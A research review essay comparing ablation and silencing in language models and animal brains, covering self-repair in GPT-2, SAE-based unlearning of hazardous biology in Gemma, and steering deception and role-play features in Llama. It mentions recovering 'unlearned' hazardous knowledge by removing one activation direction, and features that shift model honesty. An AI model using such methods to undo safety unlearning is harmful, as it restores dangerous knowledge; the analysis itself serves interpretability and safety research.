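In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) scaled and reversed the signal from two of GPT-2 small's name movers, using 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was the right answer. For each pair, they multiplied each name mover's deviation from the midpoint of its two activations by a factor λ. Reflection (λ = −1) replaces the activation on one prompt with exactly the activation from the other, so it is also a form of resampling.

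As λ fell from 1 to −1, the contributions of seven of the ten later heads in the circuit changed almost linearly, all opposing the change in the name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, with its support for the original answer rising by 0.886 logits for each unit that λ fell, seven times as much as the next steepest head's. Copy suppression predicts this direction. Once the name movers copy "John" instead of "Mary", head 10.7 should suppress "John", which helps "Mary".

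Head 11.10 was the exception, with a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues changed head 10.7 together with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight, which suggests that head 11.10 had been responding largely to head 10.7. They also tested four larger models on judging statements true or false. In each model, they found the one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, then scaled and reversed this signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

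Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens because heads that already oppose the answer in the intact model oppose it less, and that no dormant backup switches on. Their evidence is stronger for head 10.7 than for the backup heads. The midpoint and the reflected activation both preserve the part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on which name is correct. A backup head that responds to the loss of this shared output would stay largely inactive in their experiment but could switch on under zeroing. This may be why the backup heads had such shallow slopes, even though their contribution nearly tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

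The straight lines are also approximate. In the true-or-false task, a curve predicted the responses at intermediate values of λ better than a line did. Beyond λ = −1, the responses levelled off in both tasks. Negating the name movers about zero would reverse their shared output as well as the choice of name, so it could still do much more than twice the damage of removing them.

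## Temporary silencing and permanent loss in animal brains

A brain's compensation for a lost part, unlike self-repair in a language model, can develop over hours and days, so disabling the same tissue for different lengths of time can produce opposite results. Brief silencing usually does more harm than a permanent lesion. Neuroscientists have mostly explained this by assuming that animals with lesions find other ways to do the task, so many trust brief silencing more because it leaves no time for that. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that brief silencing can also mislead, because it can disrupt other areas that rely on the silenced one.

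### Rats and songbirds

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements to fill the interval. In earlier experiments, rats kept this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, both the timing and the movements deteriorated badly. The drug did more harm than the lesions had, even though it reached a much smaller volume of tissue. The researchers later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat performed as well as it had before the lesion.

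Motor cortex is still useful to a rat. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, had rats cross an obstacle course. Over repeated trials, rats without motor cortex did as well as intact rats on many measures, but they coped clearly worse when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed.

To find out why silencing and removal differ, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, because researchers know the circuit for birdsong much better. A small area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is essential for song and probably generates its timing. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds did not sing for a day, but the songs they sang on the second day were close to the originals.

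Muscimol in Nif had a very different effect. Five injected birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but they produced the variable, unstructured sounds of young birds just starting to learn. Adult birds that have lost HVC sing in much the same way, which suggested that silencing Nif had disrupted HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect song.

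Nobody had observed HVC during the silent first day after a lesion. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. Four birds lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif. In these birds, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, meaning the remaining shortfall shrank by about 63% every 3.4 hours. The birds sang again after an average of 1.3 hours. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but their songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. HVC's activity changed more when a lesion destroyed more of Nif, so the current itself is unlikely to have caused the change.

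Neurons that have been too quiet can become easier to excite, a form of self-regulation called homeostasis. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link triggers the next. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it normally receives 7 from the previous link and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 7, so it stays silent and the song stops. If its threshold gradually falls to 6, an input of 7 is enough and the chain works again. In the simulation, losing Nif slowed the chain and often stopped it early, until homeostasis restored it. The real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered.

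These results are consistent with homeostasis, but the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms. They tested the downstream explanation only in birds. It may also apply to the rats, but the circuits that support the lever skill are still unknown.

### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive for a behaviour if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system cannot supply. They call it permissive if the behaviour depends on its activity in the short term but it provides no essential information. By this definition, Nif is permissive for adult song. An area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. Nif is probably instructive for song learning, because it supplies HVC with auditory signals that young birds need to imitate a song.

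In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC did not measurably change the songs of four adult birds, although such light altered HVC's activity under anaesthesia. If HVC needed moment-by-moment instructions from Nif, the pulses should have caused errors, unless they were too weak or too short.

Recovery after a lesion is not enough to show that an area is permissive because, as Slonina and colleagues point out, another circuit could take over the role of an area that was originally instructive. A behaviour can also recover without the brain returning to its original state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently blocked the output of some of HVC's inhibitory neurons. Within ten days, the birds' songs bore no resemblance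 to the originals. By about 70 days they were very similar again, yet HVC was still much less active at night than in control birds. The best evidence for Nif's permissive role is therefore that HVC's original activity pattern during song returned within days.

### Whisker touch and pure tones

Other studies found the same conflict between silencing and lesions, but homeostasis explains their results less well. In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to detect a pole with one whisker and release a lever for water. Silencing the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, made the mice less accurate. This was partly because they moved the whisker less vigorously and touched the pole less often, but they also needed stronger contact before they responded.

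After researchers removed the barrel cortex of mice, the animals performed worse the next day but recovered completely by the second session. Mice that rested for three days after the operation still did badly in their first session and improved only after it. Recovery therefore required renewed experience with the task, whereas time alone should have been enough if homeostasis alone had restored the behaviour. Additional damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevented recovery.

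Barrel cortex was not essential for learning the task either. Of 14 mice that lost it before training, 9 learned to detect the pole, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice. According to Hong and colleagues, barrel cortex and other structures may both be able to guide the behaviour, or the sudden loss of barrel cortex may disrupt the structures that normally guide it.

In a study of hearing, silencing and lesions had conflicting effects, even when mice were tested within hours of the lesion. O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, taught mice to lick one port after a low tone and another after a high one. When they silenced auditory cortex during the tone on a random 10% of trials, accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Five other mice scored 96.3% before a lesion of the same area and 95.7% about four hours after it.

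To test whether the mice only needed a few hours to adapt, O'Sullivan and colleagues suppressed auditory cortex for 20 trials in a row. Accuracy dropped by 12% on the first trial and partly recovered on the second, but it stayed below normal for the rest of the block. It had not fully recovered after 200 trials, or about 20 minutes. According to a dissertation on this work, *The Role of Auditory Cortex in Sound Perception and Discrimination*, the deficit remained even when suppression lasted as long as the recovery period after the lesions. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that injury may trigger a rapid compensation that temporary silencing does not.

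One less dramatic explanation is that the lesions may have spared enough tissue for an easy task. They destroyed only 57% of auditory cortex on average, while the light reached all of its frequency-mapped fields. Accuracy did not depend measurably on lesion size, but five mice are too few to settle this. Another explanation is that the longer suppression was incomplete. Its rapid pulses of light only halved the neurons' spontaneous firing, from 1.8 to 0.9 spikes per second. Downstream areas may have responded to the remaining activity as if it were a real signal about the tone, much like spoofing in an artificial network, whereas destroyed tissue sends no signal.

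### When either of two areas is enough

Electrically stimulating either a monkey's frontal eye field, in the cortex, or its superior colliculus, in the midbrain, triggers saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift its gaze. In the lesion studies that Bell and Bultitude review, monkeys that lost one of these areas had only temporary difficulty with saccades, while monkeys that lost both had lasting deficits. An experimenter who removed only one area and waited for the monkey to recover would have concluded that the area was dispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit works the same way when a component needs only one of its two inputs.

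These results suggested two independent pathways, each able to move the eyes on its own. If so, stimulating the frontal eye field should work even when the colliculus is silent. Another group tested this by temporarily silencing the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. In about half the cases, stimulation no longer evoked a saccade, and in the rest, the saccades landed with abnormal scatter. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one area can compensate for the other, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. Otchy and colleagues' work suggests another possibility, that the sudden loss of background input from the colliculus kept the brainstem circuits that drive the eyes from responding normally to the frontal eye field.

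*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that suppressing a frontal area on one side of the brain severely impaired mice's eye movements towards the opposite side on the first day. Over the following days, the same suppression lost its effect, and more neurons in the matching area of the other hemisphere came to encode the affected movements. The deficit returned when the researchers suppressed that area too, which indicates that it had been compensating.

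### Three stages of silencing in mouse visual cortex

Permanent lesions can also exaggerate an area's role, because they often damage more than their target. Bell and Bultitude give an example from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Monkeys had trouble relearning which object brought a reward after surgeons removed this area by suction, but not after an injected toxin killed its neurons and spared the nerve fibres passing through. Cutting mainly those fibres reproduced the deficit. However, both the suction and the toxin left monkeys unable to lower the value they placed on a food after eating their fill of it, so the area itself seems to matter for updating value.

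In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) wanted to imitate a lesion without destroying anything. They studied primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that had learned to lick when they saw a striped pattern. They varied the pattern's contrast and measured the detection threshold, the contrast at which the hit rate was halfway between its lowest and highest levels. A higher threshold means the mice see faint patterns less well.

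After a lesion of V1, the threshold rose and then partly recovered over the following week. This left V1's role unclear. The remaining deficit could also have come from elsewhere, since many neurons had disappeared from the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to V1. Quintana and colleagues then used light to silence V1 in 13 other mice, in three stages:

1. For six days, they silenced V1 on a third of trials, chosen unpredictably. The threshold rose sharply on these trials.
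2. For another six days, they silenced V1 throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. V1 was active again between sessions. The mice recovered much of their sensitivity.
3. They returned to silencing V1 on a third of trials. The threshold on silenced trials rose again on the first day, and by the fourth day it was about as high as at the end of the first stage.

On a transition day between stages, the mice had half a session of each kind of silencing. They did not improve significantly during their first half-session of continuous silencing, so recovery took longer than about half an hour.

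Quintana and colleagues report that the mice had recovered by the first full day of the second stage. Their threshold that day was significantly better than on earlier silenced trials and not significantly worse than normal. However, the caption for the same data reverses these two comparisons, which would mean the mice had not yet recovered significantly. The evidence is more consistent for the sixth day, when the threshold was better than on silenced trials in the next round of intermittent V1 silencing and not significantly different from the threshold on normal trials.

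The third stage matters because several explanations predict the same results in the first two:

| Explanation | Intermittent silencing | Sustained silencing | Intermittent silencing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and another area adjusts to losing its input | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, but mice permanently switch to another route | Deficit | Recovery | No deficit |
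| V1 is instructive, and mice use another route only while V1 stays silent | Deficit | Recovery | Deficit |

The deficit returned, which fits only the last row. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task, but that other areas can replace it.

In the second stage, the mice's hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This is evidence against the possibility that a downstream area adjusted to V1's silence during each session but lost the adjustment overnight, when V1 was active again, leaving the mice unprepared for the third stage. If that had happened, the mice should have started every second-stage session badly and then improved.

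This makes slow homeostasis unlikely but leaves another permissive explanation. In the second stage, V1 was already silent when the session began. In the third, it fell silent between 0.3 and 3 seconds before each affected pattern appeared, so the mouse had to respond just after a sudden change. A downstream area might learn over several days to work both with and without input from V1, but need a minute or two to switch between the two states. It would perform well under continuous silencing and fail under intermittent silencing, and a deficit lasting only a minute or two could go unnoticed in the first fifth of an hour-long session. Silencing V1 in blocks of several minutes could test this by showing whether the deficit fades within each block.

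The experiment also does not identify the other route. In recordings from three mice, brief silencing reduced V1's firing by 83% and continuous silencing by 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the weak signals that remained. The partial recovery after lesions shows that mice can detect contrast without these signals, but it does not show that they did so in this experiment.

### What carries over to artificial networks

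A trained model with fixed weights does not recover over days, as an animal can after a lesion. If an experimenter zeroes an attention head on a thousand prompts, the model responds to the last prompt exactly as it would have if that prompt had come first. Backup heads can compensate within one computation, but only through existing connections. Disabling a component throughout a long text can have a different effect from disabling it at one token, because the model's processing of later tokens depends on the altered results of earlier ones. This effect ends with the text. The three-stage design would therefore show the same deficit at every stage. To imitate recovery from a lesion, a researcher would have to resume training with the component still disabled.

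The failure of HVC without Nif is much closer to the collapse of LLaMA2-7B when researchers zero its massive activations. In both, a downstream part stops working because it loses its usual background input.

Researchers who study models can avoid this problem with mean replacement. Suppose the invented HVC neuron's average input from Nif is 4. Mean replacement removes Nif's variation but keeps the 4, so the total is 7 + 4 = 11, which exceeds the threshold of 10. Lowering the threshold by 4 has the same effect, because 7 + 4 ≥ 10 and 7 ≥ 10 − 4 are the same condition. Mean replacement does immediately what homeostasis may do over a day or two in a bird.

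None of the animal experiments described here replaced an area's output with its average. Muscimol and silencing by light are closer to setting that output to zero, so a deficit on the first day can reflect either lost information or lost background input. Otchy and colleagues could record the disturbance in HVC, but they could not hold HVC's activity at its normal pattern while silencing Nif. Researchers can do the equivalent in a model to isolate a component's direct effect.

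## Biology features in Gemma: zeroing changes nothing, a negative value changes the answer

Zeroing exaggerated the role of massive activations and register content, but Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) had the opposite problem in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They tried to remove biology knowledge from two of Google's small Gemma models by changing a few SAE features. Zeroing a feature had no noticeable effect, but setting it to a large negative value made the model answer wrongly. They concluded that removing knowledge this way requires negative values. It is harder to say what the effect of a negative value reveals about the feature.

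### How the method works

Farrell and colleagues studied unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. They used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One of their models, gemma-2b-it, answered 44.0% of them correctly, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. They therefore kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the options.

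The researchers chose features by comparing text about dangerous biology with Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on the Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology text. For gemma-2b-it, they also tried choosing features by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the right answer.

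In these experiments, negative clamping applies only at tokens where a chosen feature is active. It replaces the feature's strength f with a fixed value −c at those tokens and leaves it at 0 elsewhere. If the feature's direction is d, the residual stream changes by −(f + c)d. For a feature with strength 8, zeroing moves the stream by 8 units against d, negation by 16, and a clamp at −20 by 28. SAE features are never negative in normal operation, so negation and negative clamping create off-distribution states.

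### One feature and one question

Feature 9163, in layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, activates on text about evolution, mutation, adaptation and selective pressure. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the WMDP text and 2.6 on an equally large sample of web text.

One of the questions asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The right answer, A, is that human activities exert selective pressure, and the feature is active mainly on that option. Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature at values from 0 to −200:

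| Clamped value | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | Probability shifts from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | Roughly constant |

Simply negating the feature would probably not have been enough, because that could take it no lower than −10.88, where the answer was only starting to shift.

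The model assigned almost all its probability to a wrong answer, whereas a model that had merely lost a fact might be expected to spread its probability over the options. This looks more like what Li and Janson call spoofing than like deletion. But deletion could also explain the result. Option C says that captive bats get more infections because of their lower resistance to antibiotics, which repeats the question's wording but attributes the resistance to the bats instead of their bacteria. A model without the relevant knowledge might choose it because of the familiar wording.

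With the feature clamped, the model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options, close to the 18 expected from guessing. Results varied for other features and questions, from 2 wrong orders to all 24.

The lack of an effect at zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probability close to 1 can hide a large change in the logits. Suppose A's logit exceeds C's by 14 + f, where f is the feature's strength, and f is normally 8. If the other two options are negligible, the probabilities are:

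| Feature strength | A's lead in logits | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (normal) | 22 | above 0.999999 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.999999 |
| −5 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| −10 | 4 | 0.98 |
| −14 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −19 | −5 | 0.007 |

This straight-line response closely matches the pattern that Farrell and colleagues found. Zeroing removes 8 of the 22 points of A's lead, yet A's probability falls by less than one in a million. Farrell and colleagues report that the logits also began to move only between −10 and −15, so the real response probably bends, which the probabilities alone could not have shown.

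### Spare copies and missing pieces

Zeroing could also fail because the model has other copies of the same information. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and the model may store the information at more than one token. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for avoiding zeroing in *Many Are My Names*, a study of Gemma 3 that used a newer family of SAEs. In their preliminary check, zeroing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it.

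Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs that Farrell, Lau and Conmy helped to develop. Pushing hard on a few features can change behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but zeroing removes the concept only if the experimenter has found all of its features.

Redundancy is an easy explanation to suggest after a failed intervention, though, and the evidence often fits another one. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) zeroed four features linked to an unwanted behaviour, which still occurred 88% of the time. The author attributes this to redundant circuits. But doubling the features or multiplying them by five had no significant effect either, so the features may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

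*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examined calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zeroing 300 features one at a time changed the calibration error by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with 50 to 300 of the most influential features together did not improve calibration. If the features had been redundant copies of a useful signal, steering many of them at once should have worked better.

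Another possibility is that the SAE captured only part of the concept. Experimenters usually leave in place the part of the activation vector that the SAE misses, so zeroing a feature cannot affect it. That part can be large. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the activations of their second model, gemma-2-2b-it, with the SAE's approximation, the prediction loss rose by 0.886, which means the model typically gave the correct next token less than half its usual probability.

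In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) offer a reason why narrow topics suffer most. Training rewards an SAE for reproducing whatever varies most, and a narrow topic contributes little variation. They studied a Qwen model that had learned facts about invented authors, some of which they wanted to remove. The three main directions of variation in the background text had about 329 times the variance of the three main directions left in the target text after they removed the background directions.

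They then trained an SAE both to reconstruct activations and to separate the target from the background. The best features of an ordinary SAE were about 1.9 times as active on the target as on the background, compared with about 24.5 times for the new SAE. The new SAE also removed the target facts with much less damage to other knowledge. This supports the idea that ordinary SAEs capture narrow concepts poorly, although feature 9163 represents a broader topic than a single author.

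### A vote that one component can overturn

Both explanations assume that the feature normally helps to produce the right answer. But a large reversed vector might override the decision whatever the feature normally does. For example, three components might each contribute +1 to a vote, with the model answering "yes" if the sum is positive:

| First component | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 3 | Yes |
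| 0 (zeroing) | 2 | Yes |
| −1 (negation) | 1 | Yes |
| −3 (negative clamping) | −1 | No |

The component supplies a third of the sum, which an experimenter could see by measuring the sum instead of the answer. Someone who recorded only the answers would call the component irrelevant after zeroing it and decisive after clamping it at −3.

A component that normally contributes nothing can also overturn the vote. Setting it to −4 gives 3 − 4 = −1, the same result as clamping a real voter at −3. The reversal therefore doesn't show that a component played any part in the original decision. The useful comparison is between the effect of pushing along the component's direction and the effect of pushing equally hard along other directions.

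### The same trigger with a random direction

In negative clamping, the SAE's encoder determines at which tokens the feature is active, and so where the intervention happens, while the decoder supplies the direction that the experimenter adds. To separate these two roles, Farrell and colleagues paired each biology feature with a randomly chosen feature. Whenever the biology feature was active, they clamped the random feature to a large negative value instead. This kept the intervention at the same tokens but used a direction unrelated to biology.

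When random directions replaced the biology directions in gemma-2-2b-it, unlearning fell sharply and the loss on web text was higher, so the biology directions did something that random ones could not. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well. Feature 9163, the most striking example, comes from gemma-2b-it, where the control showed no sign of a specific role. But the control used a group of features, so it doesn't establish whether feature 9163 alone has such a role. The difference between the two results can't be attributed to the models themselves, because the experiments also used different SAEs, layers and ways of choosing features.

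Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features in gemma-2b-it that were active on the question about bats. Some had no effect, and others changed answers but had large side effects. Only biology features caused significant unlearning with few side effects. This difference may not show that the biology features have a specific role. Each random feature was clamped whenever it was active, which may have been on all kinds of text, while the biology features may have had fewer side effects only because they are rarely active outside biology.

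Danilov and colleagues also compared real features with random directions. They added each direction to the residual stream at twice a typical feature's peak strength, with both positive and negative signs, and looked for a consistent change in the generated text. Of 50 random directions per layer, 72%, 60% and 40% produced such a change in the early, middle and late layers they studied. Most of the real features' effects fit a clear category, but most of the random directions' effects did not. Some real features, but no random directions, made a role-played character behave like the default assistant.

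A strong push in almost any direction can therefore change behaviour, so to tell whether a direction is meaningful, we have to look at how the behaviour changes. Multiple-choice accuracy discards most of that information because every wrong answer counts as unlearning. Ravfogel and colleagues had a stronger test in BERT because they predicted which mistake the reversal should cause, whereas Farrell and colleagues made no such prediction about option C.

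### Side effects and the comparison with fine-tuning

For feature 9163, the side effects were small. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went below −30. The loss on web text grew by several orders of magnitude at stronger clamps, but it started so low that it stayed very small.

One feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in gemma-2-2b-it. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes the weights to disrupt activations on hazardous text and preserve them on Wikipedia text. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping reduced performance on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing more than RMU did. Clamping appeared to raise the loss on web text less than RMU did, and clamping 10 features raised it less than clamping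 20 or 50.

RMU may also work partly by overriding the model's decision. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A for 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. Farrell and colleagues also cite work by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who recovered a significant share of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations. The model had apparently learned to detect hazardous prompts and add a large vector to the residual stream, much as negative clamping does.

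Some of the questions don't test biology knowledge very well. The longest option is correct in 42% of them. For 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it picked the right option in all 24 orders of the options, even when the prompt left out the question. A drop in accuracy on these may reflect the loss of a test-taking shortcut.

### Clamping only when the prompt looks hazardous

Later methods greatly reduced the side effects by changing when features are clamped. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) first calculate the share of a prompt's tokens on which any chosen feature is active. If that share is higher than in about 95% of Wikipedia texts, they clamp all the chosen features at every token, including tokens where the features were inactive. Otherwise they don't intervene.

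They tested gemma-2-2b-it on 522 WMDP questions and 305 unrelated ones that it had originally answered correctly in every order. For each method, they report the version with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated questions:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
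| Clamping by prompt | 29.64% | 99.34% |

When they clamped their own selection of features without checking the whole prompt, values below −100 also removed the knowledge, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell. The prompt-based method's better trade-off therefore comes largely from choosing when to intervene. That method worked about equally well with clamps from −100 to −500, as would be expected if the clamp overrides the model's decision, because a more negative value changes nothing once the decision has flipped.

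In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped five biology features in gemma-2-2b at −300. This lowered the model's accuracy on all the WMDP biology questions from 58.60% to 29.85%. In another version, they used ten biology features only as the trigger and clamped a feature unrelated to biology, one associated with refusing requests, at −500. Accuracy fell to 27.18%, close to chance.

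If the refusal feature's label is right, a negative value should make refusals less likely, so the feature's normal function does not easily explain the result. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the model produced gibberish. This version also lowered accuracy on general questions from 57.10% to 53.52%, while the biology features lowered it to 55.17%.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a classifier on SAE features to detect when a model's output was approaching forbidden knowledge, and replaced the reply with "I don't know" without editing any features. This lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions more than the fine-tuning methods did, with almost no loss on general questions. A feature can thus be an excellent detector of biology even if the model does not use its direction to recall biology.

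### Zeroing with newer autoencoders and better-chosen features

These newer unlearning results don't show whether zeroing still fails, because the experiments concentrated on stronger interventions. Muhamed and colleagues varied the clamp from −10 to −500, and the unlearning test in *SAEBench* uses only negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an SAE whose features can be negative in normal operation, but its unlearning test also clamps them to negative values. Zehavi and colleagues subtracted a multiple α of each feature's contribution, so α = 1 zeroes the contribution and α = 2 reverses its sign. Their search for the best α started from 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which leaves out zeroing.

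Karvonen and colleagues did use zeroing in a different test. They took a classifier that was meant to recognise people's professions but also relied on their gender, zeroed the SAE features most closely related to gender (usually 20), and checked whether it got better at recognising professions. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best, and they generally improved as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Most other types got worse as they grew, probably because larger SAEs split concepts into more pieces. Because the classifier worked directly on the SAE's approximation, the test could not detect copies elsewhere in the model or information the SAE missed.

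Zeroing can also look ineffective when the features are poorly chosen. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's output. Zeroing the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, while zeroing the top feature barely changed it, despite changing the activation vector four times as much.

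They predicted the effects of zeroing much better with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of the cases where it had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on association. Zeroing groups of up to ten features also had larger effects when the groups were chosen by gradient rather than by correlation. Farrell and colleagues' ranking by frequency relies on association, so it may have missed features that would have had an effect when zeroed.

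Predictions based on gradients become unreliable for large interventions. When Guo, Li and Chen pushed a feature's direction by five times its maximum strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Experimenters often work in this range. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, that interesting changes in behaviour usually require values outside a feature's normal range. They typically tried values up to 10 times the feature's maximum in either direction, and found that about 100 times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The −20 that reversed the answer about bats is moderate by comparison, since its magnitude is less than twice feature 9163's maximum.

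## Deception features and reports of experience: pushing in both directions

Farrell and colleagues pushed their biology features only downwards. Many experimenters push a feature both ways and expect opposite effects if it does what they think it does. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found opposite effects when they steered features linked to deception and role-play in the language model Llama 3.3 70B and asked it whether it was conscious. The model answered yes in 96% of trials when they pushed the features down and in 16% when they pushed them up.

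The experiment gives evidence about whether the model's usual denials of experience match what it represents internally as true, but it cannot show whether the model is conscious.

### Prompts, features and strengths

Berg and colleagues first prompted the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt didn't mention consciousness. After the model replied, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest, direct answer.

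In a separate experiment, they gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models the same prompt with a more open question, and the models reported experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven almost never did so after control prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or with no preparatory prompt. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial without a preparatory prompt.

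Outside researchers cannot reach the activations of those models, so Berg and colleagues did the steering in Llama, using SAE features from the interpretability company Goodfire. They tested six features individually, with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They added each one at 13 strengths between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten trials per strength. On a web page about the study, Berg and colleagues give the results, which average out as follows:

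| Strength added | Affirmative answers, average of six features |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 85% |
| −0.4 | 75% |
| −0.3 | 73% |
| −0.2 | 43% |
| 0 | 30% |
| +0.1 | 13% |
| +0.3 | 12% |
| +0.6 | 10% |

The figures of 96% and 16% come from pushing two to four features at once, each by 0.4 to 0.6, in 50 trials per direction.

The dose curve, which is the series of effects at different strengths, shows that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky setting and that most of the rise happens by −0.3. It is less informative about which push has the larger effect. All six features have exactly 30% at zero, so the baseline probably comes from one set of ten answers. With three yes answers out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it were 44%, both pushes would change the odds of a yes by the same factor.

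### The argument that the denials are role-play

Strengthening the model's role-play features made it claim to be conscious less often. If it made those claims because the prompt invited it to play a part, they should have become more frequent. Berg and colleagues infer that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience, not when it affirms it.

The model was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered 44% truthfully with the features pushed down and 20% with them pushed up, and the difference went the same way in 28 of 29 categories. This suggests that the features affect honesty in general, not only talk about consciousness.

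Two other results are meant to rule out simpler explanations. With the control prompts, steering in either direction produced no reports of experience, so pushing the features down doesn't make the model claim experience in every context. Steering also had little effect on violent, sexual and other content that safety training discourages. If pushing the features down cancelled that training, such content should have increased.

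Berg and colleagues don't conclude that the model is conscious. They acknowledge that it might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case deception features would not reveal the imitation.

The supporting tests have two weaknesses. The truthfulness test compares the model with the features pushed up to the model with them pushed down, but includes no score for the unsteered model, so damage from pushing the features up could explain the whole gap. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA can also reflect a misconception rather than a lie.

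The control prompts may have hidden an effect because affirmative answers to them were so rare. With the self-referential prompt, pushing the features down raised affirmative answers from about 30% to 96%, which multiplies the odds by 56. If the chance of a yes after a control prompt is 1 in 10,000, the same factor raises it to only about 1 in 180, so 20 trials per condition would probably still have shown none. The test of discouraged content has a similar problem, since most scores were close to 1, the lowest possible on a five-point scale. The clearest change in that test came from pushing the features up rather than down, which raised toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05.

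### What pushing a feature down does to it

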